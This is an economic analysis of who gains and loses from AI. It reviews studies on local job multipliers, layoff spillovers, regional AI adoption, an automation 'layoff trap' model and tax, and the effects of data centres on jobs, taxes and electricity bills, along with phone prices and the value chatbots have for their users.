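In the central scenario, AI raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country, which adds about 1% to 10% to income over ten years. The largest gains go to the United States, other rich countries that specialise in services such as finance (including Switzerland and the United Kingdom), and rich countries that seem well prepared to adopt AI (including Israel, South Korea and Sweden). On average, the gains would be about 50% larger if firms adopted AI as fast as people took up mobile phones, and about 40% smaller if adoption were as slow as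 it was for electricity.

Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Filippucci and colleagues also simulated what happens if a single country fails to adopt AI. That country still benefits from cheaper imports but loses export income, so its overall gain is modest. Countries that export the services in which AI raises productivity most lose the most competitiveness.

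Countries may also learn to use AI from their trading partners, for example when a local firm buys foreign software that includes it. If these learning effects are strong, the productivity gain triples in some Latin American countries and grows by 30% to 40% in several central and eastern European ones, but most other countries gain little extra. Effects of this size are much stronger than earlier research on the spread of innovations has found.

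AI may let companies bring customer service home from India and the Philippines, just as robots let some American manufacturers make parts at home instead of buying them from Mexico. This is the change that Indian and Philippine workers have most reason to fear, but Filippucci and colleagues only mention it and don't include it in their model. They also assume that the share of people in work stays the same in every country, so a country can gain in their simulations even if many of its call-centre workers would lose their jobs in practice.

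## What happens to the places where exposed workers live and spend?

Office workers spend much of their pay near home and work, so a city that loses office jobs may also lose jobs in shops, restaurants and cleaning. Economists measure this effect with the local multiplier, the number of extra local jobs that follow when a business that sells outside the area, such as an insurer with customers nationwide, adds one job. If the multiplier also works in reverse, it shows roughly how many other local jobs disappear when an office job is lost.

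### How many local jobs depend on one office job?

The best-known estimate comes from the economist Enrico Moretti (2010), who compared US cities between 1980 and 2000. He calculated that each new job in a tradable industry, one that sells outside the city, led to 1.59 more in businesses that serve the city. Van Dijk (2015) reconstructed the calculation from Moretti's files in *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*. Where national trends made a city's tradable employment grow by 1%, employment in its local businesses grew by about 0.335%. Local businesses employed about 4.75 times as many people as tradable ones, so this equals about 1.59 local jobs for each tradable job (0.335 × 4.75).

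Van Dijk then changed some of Moretti's methodological choices. Moretti had counted only manufacturing as tradable, but cities also sell services elsewhere, as New York does with finance. Moretti had also used national trends that included the city under study, even though a large city can drive a national trend by itself. With these and a few smaller corrections, the multiplier falls to 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 1.4.

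Later estimates differ widely, even when the same economist made them. Van Dijk (2017), in *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities*, found 1.6 to 1.7 extra jobs, while Van Dijk (2018), in *Robustness of econometrically estimated local multipliers across different methods and data*, found 1.17 to 1.93. The second range seems to include the original job, because the 2018 paper gives Moretti's estimate as 2.6, which would leave only 0.17 to 0.93 extra jobs. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, also count the original job. Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, found half an extra job when they included less populous regions and used finer industry categories. What Works Growth's review of studies, *What does the evidence tell us about the employment multiplier effect*, reports an average close to one.

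Most of these sources also give a figure for well-paid, skilled or high-tech jobs. The table subtracts the original job wherever a source included it:

| Source | Extra jobs per average job | Extra jobs per better job |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti's method | 1.59 | – |
| van Dijk, 2015 | 0.84 | – |
| van Dijk, 2017 | 1.6 to 1.7 | 2.0 to 2.3 (high-wage) |
| Van Dijk, 2018 | 0.17 to 0.93 | – |
| Bartik and Sotherland | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 1.0 (high-tech) |
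| Osman and Kemeny | 0.5 | under 1 (high-tech) |
| What Works Growth | about 1 | 2.5 (high-skilled), 1.9 (tech) |

Better-paid jobs have larger multipliers, partly because the workers have more to spend and partly because technology firms benefit from being near one another. Bartik and Sotherland estimate that each high-tech job brings almost two more jobs in areas that already have many technology firms.

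### A city that loses 1,000 office jobs

Suppose an insurance company replaces 1,000 office workers in one city with AI. Each earned $100,000 a year. A high estimate of the multiplier for such jobs is 2.5 and a low one is 0.5. Suppose also that shops have 15% of the city's local-service jobs, restaurants 12% and cleaning companies 3%, and that all of them shrink in proportion:

| | Jobs lost if the multiplier is 2.5 | Jobs lost if the multiplier is 0.5 |
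|---|---|---|
| Shops | 375 | 75 |
| Restaurants | 300 | 60 |
| Cleaning companies | 75 | 15 |
| Other local services, such as schools and builders | 1,750 | 350 |
| Total outside the insurance company | 2,500 | 500 |

Cleaners could lose more than their share, because the company also needs less office space cleaned.

A rough calculation of household spending suggests that the low figure is closer. The 1,000 workers earned $100 million. Suppose they kept 70% after tax and spent 60% of that at local businesses. Those businesses lose $42 million in sales. If half of that would have paid local staff earning $40,000 each, 525 people lose their jobs. They then spend less too, and after all further rounds the loss comes to about 660 jobs, or 0.66 for each office job. A multiplier of 2.5 would require much more than lost household spending, for example suppliers closing or other insurance companies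 leaving the city.

Some of the 1,000 workers will find other jobs, and new firms may move in to hire them. Bartik and Sotherland point out that when a city's employment grows, land prices and wages rise, which discourages other employers. Job losses could have the opposite effect, as cheaper offices and available staff attract new businesses. Estimates that cover ten years or more already include much of this adjustment, so subtracting it again would be double counting. The city could therefore be worse off in the first few years than the long-run multiplier implies.

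Lower prices would do little to help this city. If the insurance company passes on $60 million of its savings and 1% of its customers live there, residents save $600,000 a year, compared with $100 million in lost pay. The clients of a local accounting firm, by contrast, mostly live in the same town and can spend their savings there. Residents of the insurance city also gain when firms elsewhere use AI to cut prices, but so do people in cities that lost no jobs.

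The example also assumes that all the jobs disappear at once. If the company stops hiring graduates, as US employers seem to be doing in exposed occupations, the city loses trade more slowly, and part of the loss is spending by young people who never move there.

### What happens near a mass layoff?

Multiplier studies mix growing and shrinking cities, so studies of mass layoffs are a more direct guide to what happens after a city loses jobs. Those layoffs had many causes, and two German studies of them disagree about whether other local employers then shrink or grow.

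*Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2020) compared regions that had a mass layoff with similar regions that did not. The affected regions lost many more jobs than the layoff itself removed, especially at firms in the same broad industry. This pattern fits better with firms losing suppliers, customers or other advantages of a local cluster than with lower local spending as the main cause, which should have hurt shops and restaurants most.

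vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, found instead that nearby employers reduced the damage. Within a year, about a quarter of the direct job loss had been made up in the same municipality, so a layoff of 1,000 people would leave it with about 750 fewer jobs. Both findings could be correct if neighbouring firms first hire some of the laid-off workers and the wider region then declines over several years.

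Laws's *Localised employment spillovers* used the locations of all UK firms and found that, after a layoff, job losses at other firms halve with roughly every kilometre from it. These losses continued for at least five years and were strongest in businesses that serve local customers. This suggests that layoffs at a city-centre office would hurt the café downstairs much more than a café in the suburb where the staff live. If the staff already work from home most days, the suburban café may have more to lose.

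### Which places are exposed?

The places most exposed to AI mostly differ from those that lost jobs to robots. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) mapped AI adoption across 722 US commuting zones between 2000 and 2020. They identified the occupations whose job advertisements most often list machine-learning and data-analysis software, and treated growth in these occupations as a sign that firms were adopting AI. They then used a shift-share design to predict each zone's adoption from its 1980 industry mix.

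Predicted adoption is especially high in parts of California, Washington state, Texas and Arizona, and around Boston, New York, Miami, Philadelphia, Washington, D.C., and Chicago. It is low in most of the Midwest. Software, computer services, consulting and finance are among the industries that added the most AI specialists, and they are concentrated in large cities. Robots, by contrast, spread mainly through car plants and other factories.

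Some places adopted more AI than would be expected from their old industries. Salt Lake City, Boulder and Bozeman, Montana, have become technology hubs since 1980, helped by nearby research institutions and low living costs. A map based on what AI can do, rather than on who builds it, would give more weight to clerical work, which Brookings found is spread fairly evenly across the country.

Like exposure scores for occupations, these maps do not measure harm. A city with many programmers could gain jobs if its software companies sell much more software. A map of workplaces can also miss where workers spend their money. If a bank in Manhattan replaces clerks who commute from New Jersey, shops in New Jersey may lose more sales than those in Manhattan.

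### Local job losses before ChatGPT

Actual changes in employment are more informative than maps. In the two decades before ChatGPT, employment fared worse in zones that adopted more AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that in a zone with one standard deviation more adoption, the share of people with a job grew by about 1 percentage point less over a decade. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs were not looking for work. Huang also estimates local losses for roughly the second of these decades.

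Essentially all of the job losses were among less-educated workers. Employment among highly educated workers did not change measurably overall, though it rose in science and technology occupations. Jobs in the best-paid tenth of occupations increased, while the largest losses were in the lowest-paid two-fifths. People aged 25 to 44 accounted for almost 90% of the fall, whereas in exposed occupations it is workers under 26 who have recently fallen behind.

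Some of these losses may be indirect. Nearly all the effect came from AI adoption outside manufacturing, yet factories accounted for about 45% of the lost jobs and services for about 60%. (The shares total more than 100% because farming and other primary industries gained a few jobs.) An AI system at a bank doesn't directly replace a machine operator, but a local factory could lose orders or a supplier as a result.

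Another possibility is that something else was reducing factory work in the same places. For example, technology cities became expensive, and factories may have left because of high rents. Bonfiglioli and colleagues compared each zone's second decade with its first, which removes any steady local trend, and still found the loss. They also found that AI adoption was not related to job losses in the same zones between 1980 and 2000.

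The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate more than doubles when the researchers adjust for differences between zones, such as population, education, robots and Chinese imports. The estimate is also more than six times as large as the simple association between actual AI adoption and employment. The researchers attribute that gap to local booms, which can hide part of the harm to employment in the simple association.

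### Why new skills can raise local employment when AI skills don't

In a more recent International Monetary Fund (IMF) report, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) find that technology can also help people in low-skilled local jobs. They used millions of online job postings to track skills that employers had rarely asked for in the early 2010s. More than half of these skills are in information technology, such as using cloud computing platforms, and others are in fields such as health care. Employers in rich countries now ask for at least one of these skills in about one in ten postings.

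The researchers compared US commuting zones between 2013 and 2023. They predicted demand for new skills from each zone's occupations in 2000 and from early demand in California and the United Kingdom. When the share of job postings that asked for new skills rose by 1 percentage point, local wages rose by 2.3% and employment by 1.3%, relative to other zones. The actual rise was 3.3 points, which implies gains of about 7.6% in wages and 4.3% in employment.

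Managers, engineers and others in high-skill occupations gained most. Workers in low-skill occupations also gained, while clerks and factory workers had no clear gain. Autor and Dorn found a similar pattern for earlier computers. The gains in low-skill occupations probably came from people with higher incomes buying more services, but this is Jaumotte and colleagues' interpretation, as they did not observe what households bought.

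Many of the new jobs may have gone to people who moved in rather than to existing residents, because population rose by an estimated 5.3%, more than the 4.3% rise in employment. In Germany, where the data cover only 2019 to 2023, a 1-point increase raised local wages by 0.9% and had no measurable effect on employment.

When Jaumotte and colleagues looked only at AI skills, the job gains disappeared. They divided occupations by exposure to AI and by complementarity, which is how likely AI is to support workers rather than replace them. About 30% of workers are in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. In regions where demand for AI skills was 1 percentage point higher, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower after five years. The actual increase in demand was 0.57 points, which implies a loss of about 3.6% (6.3 × 0.57). Occupations with high exposure and high complementarity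 had no measurable loss.

There is also weak evidence that AI harms people whose work it can hardly do. Employment in the least exposed occupations was 4% to 5% lower one year and three years after AI skills appeared. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in other occupations may have spread to these. But the effect was not statistically significant in the other years, and a real loss of spending should not disappear in year two and return in year three. Overall employment didn't measurably rise or fall.

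These results conflict less with those of Bonfiglioli and colleagues than the headline figures suggest. Both studies find losses for some workers when they look specifically at AI. The IMF's gains come from a much broader set of new skills, including some that don't replace clerks, such as a nurse's ability to use a new medical device.

Part of the difference also comes from what the studies measure. A city where employment grows by 4.3% and population by 5.3% has more jobs, but a slightly smaller share of its people have one. The IMF study would count this as a gain, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues' main measure would count it as a loss. This can't explain the whole difference, because Bonfiglioli and colleagues also found a loss when they measured growth in the number of jobs.

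Neither study provides much evidence about generative AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues' latest data come from surveys between 2017 and 2021. The IMF's comparison of zones ends about a year after ChatGPT's release, so any effect it measures after five years must come from AI skills that appeared well before the release. Firms needed specialists to build most of the AI in these data, but any office worker can now use a chatbot, so the effects of generative AI could spread more evenly across places.

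### Why might firms automate more than is good for them?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that layoffs reduce other firms' sales, and that this demand externality can lead competing firms to automate so much that both workers and owners lose, even if every firm sees it coming.

Suppose seven identical firms share a market equally and pay each worker $100,000 a year. The other numbers below use the proportions in the paper's own illustrations:

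- AI can do a worker's job for $30,000, so a firm saves $70,000 by replacing one person.
- The worker replaces 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so loses $70,000.
- Workers spend half of their income on the products of these seven firms, which therefore lose $35,000 in sales.
- The firm that laid off the worker loses only a seventh of those sales, or $5,000. Its six rivals lose the other $30,000.

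The firm gains $65,000, before the cost of fitting AI into its work. In the model, that cost rises steadily from near zero for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that cost reaches $65,000, which happens at 65% of jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35,000 in lost sales and stop at 35% of jobs.

In general, the two shares are:

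share automated by competing firms = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would maximise their joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is the saving per job, N is the number of firms, and k is the cost of integrating the hardest job. The lost sales per job are ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, and η is the share of lost pay that workers replace.

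Each firm's profit rises by $1,625 per original job when all firms automate 65% of jobs, but it would rise by $6,125 if they all stopped at 35%. A firm that held back alone would not get the higher profit, because it would lose the same sales to its rivals' layoffs without the savings from automating further.

Firms can even end up worse off than they would be without AI. Suppose AI costs $70,000 per job instead of $30,000, so it saves only $30,000, and integration costs nothing. Each firm still replaces everyone, because the saving exceeds its own $5,000 share of the lost sales. But when all seven do this, each loses $35,000 in sales for every $30,000 it saves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

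In the model, more competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the full loss of sales and take it into account, while a firm with a hundred rivals would ignore almost all of it. The problem also gets worse when AI produces more than a human worker, because each firm then expects automation to win customers from its rivals, but none of them gains any if they all automate equally.

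### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose as a result, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the first example, the tax is $30,000, so the firm would gain $35,000 from replacing a worker instead of $65,000 and would automate only 35% of jobs. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then found better jobs, less spending would be lost and the tax could fall.

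Other policies change the firm's decision less, or not at all. A universal basic income gives people more to spend but doesn't affect how much a firm saves by replacing one more worker. A tax on profits takes the same share whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares in the company would narrow the gap, because they would spend some of the profits on the firms' products, but no firm would do this on its own.

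The tax would be hard to apply to generative AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a government would have to observe how much each firm automates, and suggest using payroll records and audits. Those records can show that a company dismissed 100 clerks, but not that it would have hired 100 graduates if it had not adopted a chatbot. If only one country introduced the tax, firms could move their AI use abroad, and a city or state would face the same problem sooner.

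### How much depends on the model's assumptions?

The size of the problem depends heavily on how soon people find comparable work. The next table keeps everything in the first example the same except the share of lost pay that displaced workers replace:

| Share of pay replaced | Lost sales per job | Share automated | Best share for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $35,000 | 65% | 35% |
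| 65% | $17,500 | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 70% | 70% |

If people moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would make more sense than a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have suffered large, lasting earnings losses in the past. This supports a figure below 100%, but not necessarily one as low as 30%.

In the basic model, the money saved on wages goes to owners and the people who integrate the AI, and they spend none of it on the firms' products. If they spent half of their $70,000 on these products, as workers do, the extra $35,000 in sales would cancel the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers, and show that some spending by owners narrows the gap but doesn't close it. But the assumption that owners spend nothing is extreme for a whole economy.

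That assumption is more plausible for a single industry, but it is less plausible that workers spend half their pay on that industry's products. Insurance clerks, for example, don't spend half their pay on insurance. If they spent 1%, each layoff would cost the industry $700 in sales, and seven firms acting together would make almost the same choice as seven competing ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry. That is true, but a model of many industries would also have to include what owners, AI companies and customers buy from those industries.

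Firms in the basic model produce the same amount however many workers they replace, so when spending falls, prices fall and buyers pay less for the same products. The model counts wages and profits in dollars without adjusting for these lower prices, so it exaggerates the loss to workers who keep their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves make a similar point about AI that raises output. The model also leaves out the central bank, which could cut interest rates if spending fell across the country.

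The argument about lost spending is strongest for individual cities, because a central bank can't offset lost spending in just one city. When an insurance company replaces 1,000 local workers, its shareholders may live in other states and its AI supplier may be in California. Little of the saving returns to the city's restaurants, even if national spending hasn't fallen. The restaurants don't compete with the insurer, so their losses would not appear in the insurance industry's profits, and a tax based only on those profits would not account for them.

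If the trap were already operating on a large scale, mass layoffs would coincide with falling profits in competitive industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not reached the necessary scale and speed, and they describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis under way. The payroll data are consistent with this. The jobs missing among young workers amount to at most about 0.9% of all jobs. Even if those jobs had paid average wages and the model's illustrative proportions held for the whole economy, the lost sales would be only about 0.3% of total wages (0.9% × 0.35).

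## Who gains and loses from the building of data centres?

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software, and companies are building many more of them to train and run AI. This affects people through the supply of AI rather than its use. For example, an electrician may get work building a data centre, and a family may pay more for electricity, even if no office replaces a clerk with AI.

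According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), US spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Most of that money does not go to American builders or to the towns where the data centres stand.

### Why the boom adds little to American GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP stays the same.

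Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt data-centre campus costs $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for buildings and power supply. Furman assumes that imports make up almost 90% of the value of computers but about 10% of the value of construction. At those rates, about $5.2 billion of that cost goes abroad and $3.0 billion pays for American production.

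Furman estimated the boom's effect by counting only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. If three-quarters of it went on imports, the rest was about 0.3% of GDP (1.3 × 0.25). The Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, which also allows for changes in interest rates and household spending, gives the same 0.3%, and an unemployment rate about 0.1 percentage points lower. Shareholders also spent more because AI companies' share prices rose. With that spending included, GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment 0.3 points lower, but much of the gain could disappear if share prices fell.

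Furman had earlier calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025), which made the boom look far more important. That investment includes imported equipment. Furman also said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth in other industries.

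Imports of equipment for American data centres benefit foreign manufacturers and their workers. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) describes these imports as a main way the American boom raises growth elsewhere.

### Construction workers gain, but other builders lose staff

Building a data centre takes many more people than running it. Chmura, an economic consultancy, cites an estimate of 0.7 to 2.0 construction workers per megawatt at the peak, with each building taking 18 to 36 months. A 200-megawatt campus would employ 140 to 400 builders at its busiest. The permanent jobs promised at large projects often number only a few dozen to a few hundred.

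Forecasts that include suppliers are much higher. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper about Brazil, reports a consultancy's estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data centre creates 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. Two companies, one of them a data-centre operator, commissioned that estimate. It uses an input-output table, which doesn't subtract the jobs workers leave to join the project. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that methods that allow for this usually give smaller gains.

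American data suggest that data centres have drawn construction workers from other projects more than they have increased the total number of construction workers. In the year to January 2026, total construction employment grew by only 0.5%, and employment in housebuilding fell by 1.3%, according to Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026). Furman reports that construction spending outside housing, data centres and power fell by 13% over a year, after adjusting for costs. The data-centre boom is unlikely to explain the whole fall, and higher interest rates may have contributed.

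Workers with specialised skills can double their wages by switching to data-centre projects, according to reports cited by Oxford Economics. *Data Centers*, a page from the builders' trade association AGC, reports that hourly pay in construction rose by 5.0% in the year to March 2026, compared with 3.4% across the private sector. That figure covers all construction workers, so it doesn't show how much electricians gained or how much of the rise data centres caused. In Broadband Breakfast's *Data Centers Drive High-Skilled Jobs, Officials Say*, an official of the electricians' union also credits data centres with significant growth in the skilled trades. But a housebuilder who loses an electrician has to pay more for another or finish later.

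### How much do host communities gain?

Studies disagree about how many jobs a data centre brings to its area. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared changes in employment and wages in US counties after their first data centre opened with changes in similar counties that had none. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by about 4.1% and wages by 5.5%, while less populous counties gained almost nothing. Yue and Zeng think cities gain more because they already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers a data centre needs.

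In a county with 100,000 jobs, 4.1% would be 4,100 jobs. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* gives a far lower figure, 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. It summarises a study by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who compared counties that got data centres with places where companies had announced one and then cancelled it. They chose this comparison because counties with data centres were already growing faster than others before the centres arrived.

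The gap is partly due to the studies counting different industries. The 100 to 200 jobs appear to be in data processing and telecommunications, while Yue and Zeng count every industry. But even if each of these jobs created 2.5 more locally, which is a high multiplier, 200 jobs would become only 700. The choice of comparison group probably matters too. Bahar and Wright's group is more similar to the places that got data centres, but it includes only 52 cancelled projects, and they have already revised their results once after expanding their sample.

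A third study, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), supports a lasting increase in total employment. It used a shift-share design to predict where data centres would go, based on where old transport routes and access points made it cheap to connect to long-distance fibre-optic cables. These predictions were not systematically related to how counties fared before the boom, so earlier growth is a less likely explanation for the gains.

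House prices also rise near data centres. Bahar and Wright found increases of 2% to 5%, but no change in wages. The owner of a $300,000 house would gain $6,000 to $15,000, and a local family buying it would pay that much more.

### The county collects while the state gives up revenue

Data centres can pay a lot of local property tax. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews studies in which this revenue sometimes covered a large share of a local budget or allowed lower tax rates. But many states exempt data centres from sales tax, and Virginia's exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings.

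Suppose a state exempts the equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus from a 6% sales tax, and the county charges 1% a year on the buildings and power supply. The exemption saves the company about $330 million, while the county collects $27 million a year and would take about 12 years to collect as much. The state loses the $330 million only if the company would have built there without the exemption.

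Bahar and Wright's figures suggest that many exemptions reward companies for decisions they would have made anyway. In counties where large technology companies build data centres for their own use, state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment, and power, land and fibre-optic cables matter more to the choice of site. In counties where landlords build data centres to rent out, incentives equal 62% of construction investment, so they may affect more decisions, but those data centres bring the fewest jobs.

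### How one customer's demand changes everyone's electricity bill

Regulators usually let an electricity company charge enough to cover its costs, and they decide how to divide those costs among households, businesses and factories. Power stations and lines cost much the same however much electricity people use. A large new customer lowers the average price if supplying it costs less per kilowatt-hour than the existing average, and raises the price if it costs more.

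Suppose a company sells 20 billion kWh a year, has fixed costs of $1 billion and pays 5 cents per kWh for energy. Data centres then buy another 5 billion kWh:

| | Fixed costs shared by all | Fixed cost per kWh | Energy per kWh | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $1.0 billion | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| Existing plants and lines have room | $1.1 billion | 4.4 cents | 5.0 cents | 9.4 cents |
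| The company must build new ones | $1.5 billion | 6.0 cents | 5.5 cents | 11.5 cents |
| Data centres pay for the new ones | $1.0 billion | 4.0 cents | 5.5 cents | 9.5 cents |

The last row shows the price for everyone except the data centres. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month and used to pay $100 could pay between $94 and $115, depending on how much spare capacity there is and who pays for the expansion.

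### Have data centres raised bills so far?

Average US household electricity prices rose by about 32% between July 2020 and July 2025, according to Brookings, but much of that was general inflation. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that electricity prices rose by 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than consumer prices excluding food and energy. California added few data centres relative to its electricity use but had one of the largest price increases, mainly because of wildfire costs.

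Watten and colleagues found that data centres lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, which would make data centres appear to reduce prices even if they didn't. To avoid this problem, the researchers predicted each state's data centres from the length of the interstate highways planned for it in 1947, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways. They assume that, once they account for population and economic output, the 1947 plan affects today's electricity prices only through data centres.

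Watten and colleagues' preferred estimate implies that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's electricity price by about 6%. An estimate based only on those years implies a cut of just under 3% (1.6 × 1.7%), and simpler comparisons of the same state over time show almost no effect. The evidence that data centres didn't raise average household prices in those years is therefore stronger than the evidence for a cut of any particular size. Comparing states also leaves out effects on all of them at once, such as more expensive natural gas, though the researchers expect these to have been small. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies.

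Electricity prices near data centres may still have risen. Yue and Zeng estimate an increase of about 5% after a data centre opens, in counties where the electricity company's territory was small enough to study, though they are less sure of this result than of their others. Alvarez and colleagues also find that prices rise, but only after some time. A small electricity company divides the cost of a new power line among fewer customers, so local prices can rise while the state average falls.

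The more recent evidence is worse for customers. In PJM, a grid that serves 65 million people in 13 states, the yearly cost of securing enough generating capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and Brookings attributes almost two-thirds of the increase to data centres. Their share is roughly $125 per resident, although businesses pay part of it directly. The new prices took effect in 2025, after Watten and colleagues' data end. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result, because new capacity may now cost more than the average for existing capacity.

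Making data centres pay for their own power lines might not be enough to protect households from higher bills. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates the opening of all 371 announced projects in Texas by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or $16.40 more a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. About 68% of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices, which affect every buyer, and 32% from transmission charges.

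The increase shrinks to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas power stations next to the data centres, and grows to 1.87 cents if data centres don't share the transmission costs. Many announced projects may never open, but building only a quarter of the planned capacity would still leave the wholesale part of the increase at 0.67 cents, down from 1.12 cents.

Customers also lose if an electricity company expands for data centres that never use the power. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have therefore sought minimum bills or long-term contracts for very large customers.

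### What the November ballots reveal

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved five complete bans. Their concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

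Most voters in these places evidently thought the drawbacks outweighed the jobs and tax revenue. These voters may not be typical, because such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) describes data centres as a proxy for wider worries about the cost of living, so some people may have voted against price rises that data centres didn't cause.

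### Fewer cheap phones

The data centre boom can raise the prices of phones and computers, even for people who live nowhere near a data centre. Phones, computers and AI data centres all need memory chips. According to the market research company IDC (2025), chipmakers have moved production towards more profitable memory for AI instead of expanding the supply for consumer devices. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity, according to Gangwar's (2026) article on IDC's December 2026 forecasts, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

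The fall in sales has already begun. Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The forecasts are for further falls:

| | 2025 | 2026, forecast | 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
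| Computers shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The 2025 figures for phone prices and computers, and the 2026 figures for phones, follow from the percentage changes that Gangwar reports.

The average phone price is forecast to rise by 50% in two years, but a given phone won't necessarily cost 50% more. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average also rises when cheap models disappear. Phones under $200 made up 42% of shipments in 2025 and are expected to make up 19% in 2027. If those phones cost $150 on average and no phone changed in price, this shift alone would raise the overall average to about $577, accounting for more than half of the forecast increase. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by 10% to 30%.

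The losses fall mainly on people who buy the cheapest phones. Shipments of phones under $200 would drop by 353 million, from 533 million to 180 million, while the whole market would shrink by about 314 million. Shipments of more expensive phones would therefore rise by about 40 million, partly because some models that used to cost just under $200 now cost more. Many other buyers of cheap phones would have to keep an old phone or go without.

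Some of the cost also appears in national inflation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that prices for memory chips, software and other AI-related products have risen enough to raise the headline inflation rate. Software may cost more partly because it now includes AI features, but a phone buyer who pays more for the same amount of memory gets nothing extra. IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, because new chip capacity will probably go to AI and other servers first.

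## What do consumers gain and lose?

AI can benefit both the people who use it and the customers of firms that use it. Chatbot users get help with a letter, homework or a recipe, often for free. A firm's customers, such as the accounting firm's clients, may pay less or get better service, even if they never use AI themselves. Economists have estimated how much chatbots are worth to their users, but they know much less about how AI affects prices. AI can also harm people who don't use it, for example when an employer can no longer tell a careful job application from one generated by AI.

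### What chatbots are worth to their users

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment with 1,908 American users. The researchers offered each person an amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for one month. The mean value is the area under the resulting demand curve up to $500, and the median is the amount that half of users would accept. The researchers had put the same question to about 1,500 users in July 2025.

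| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value of a month's access | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total for 2026 is $172.3 billion (115.33 million users × $124.50 a month × 12 months). Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion in 2025, so users seem to receive far more of the value than AI companies do.

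Half of users receive more than 95% of the consumer surplus from AI. The other half would give up AI for a month for $11.40 or less, so they add at most $5.70 to the mean value of $124.50. The 12% who refused even $500 add $60, nearly half the mean, if each is counted as $500. The median value is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. It is also about $9 higher for people who use AI for work, but differs little by income.

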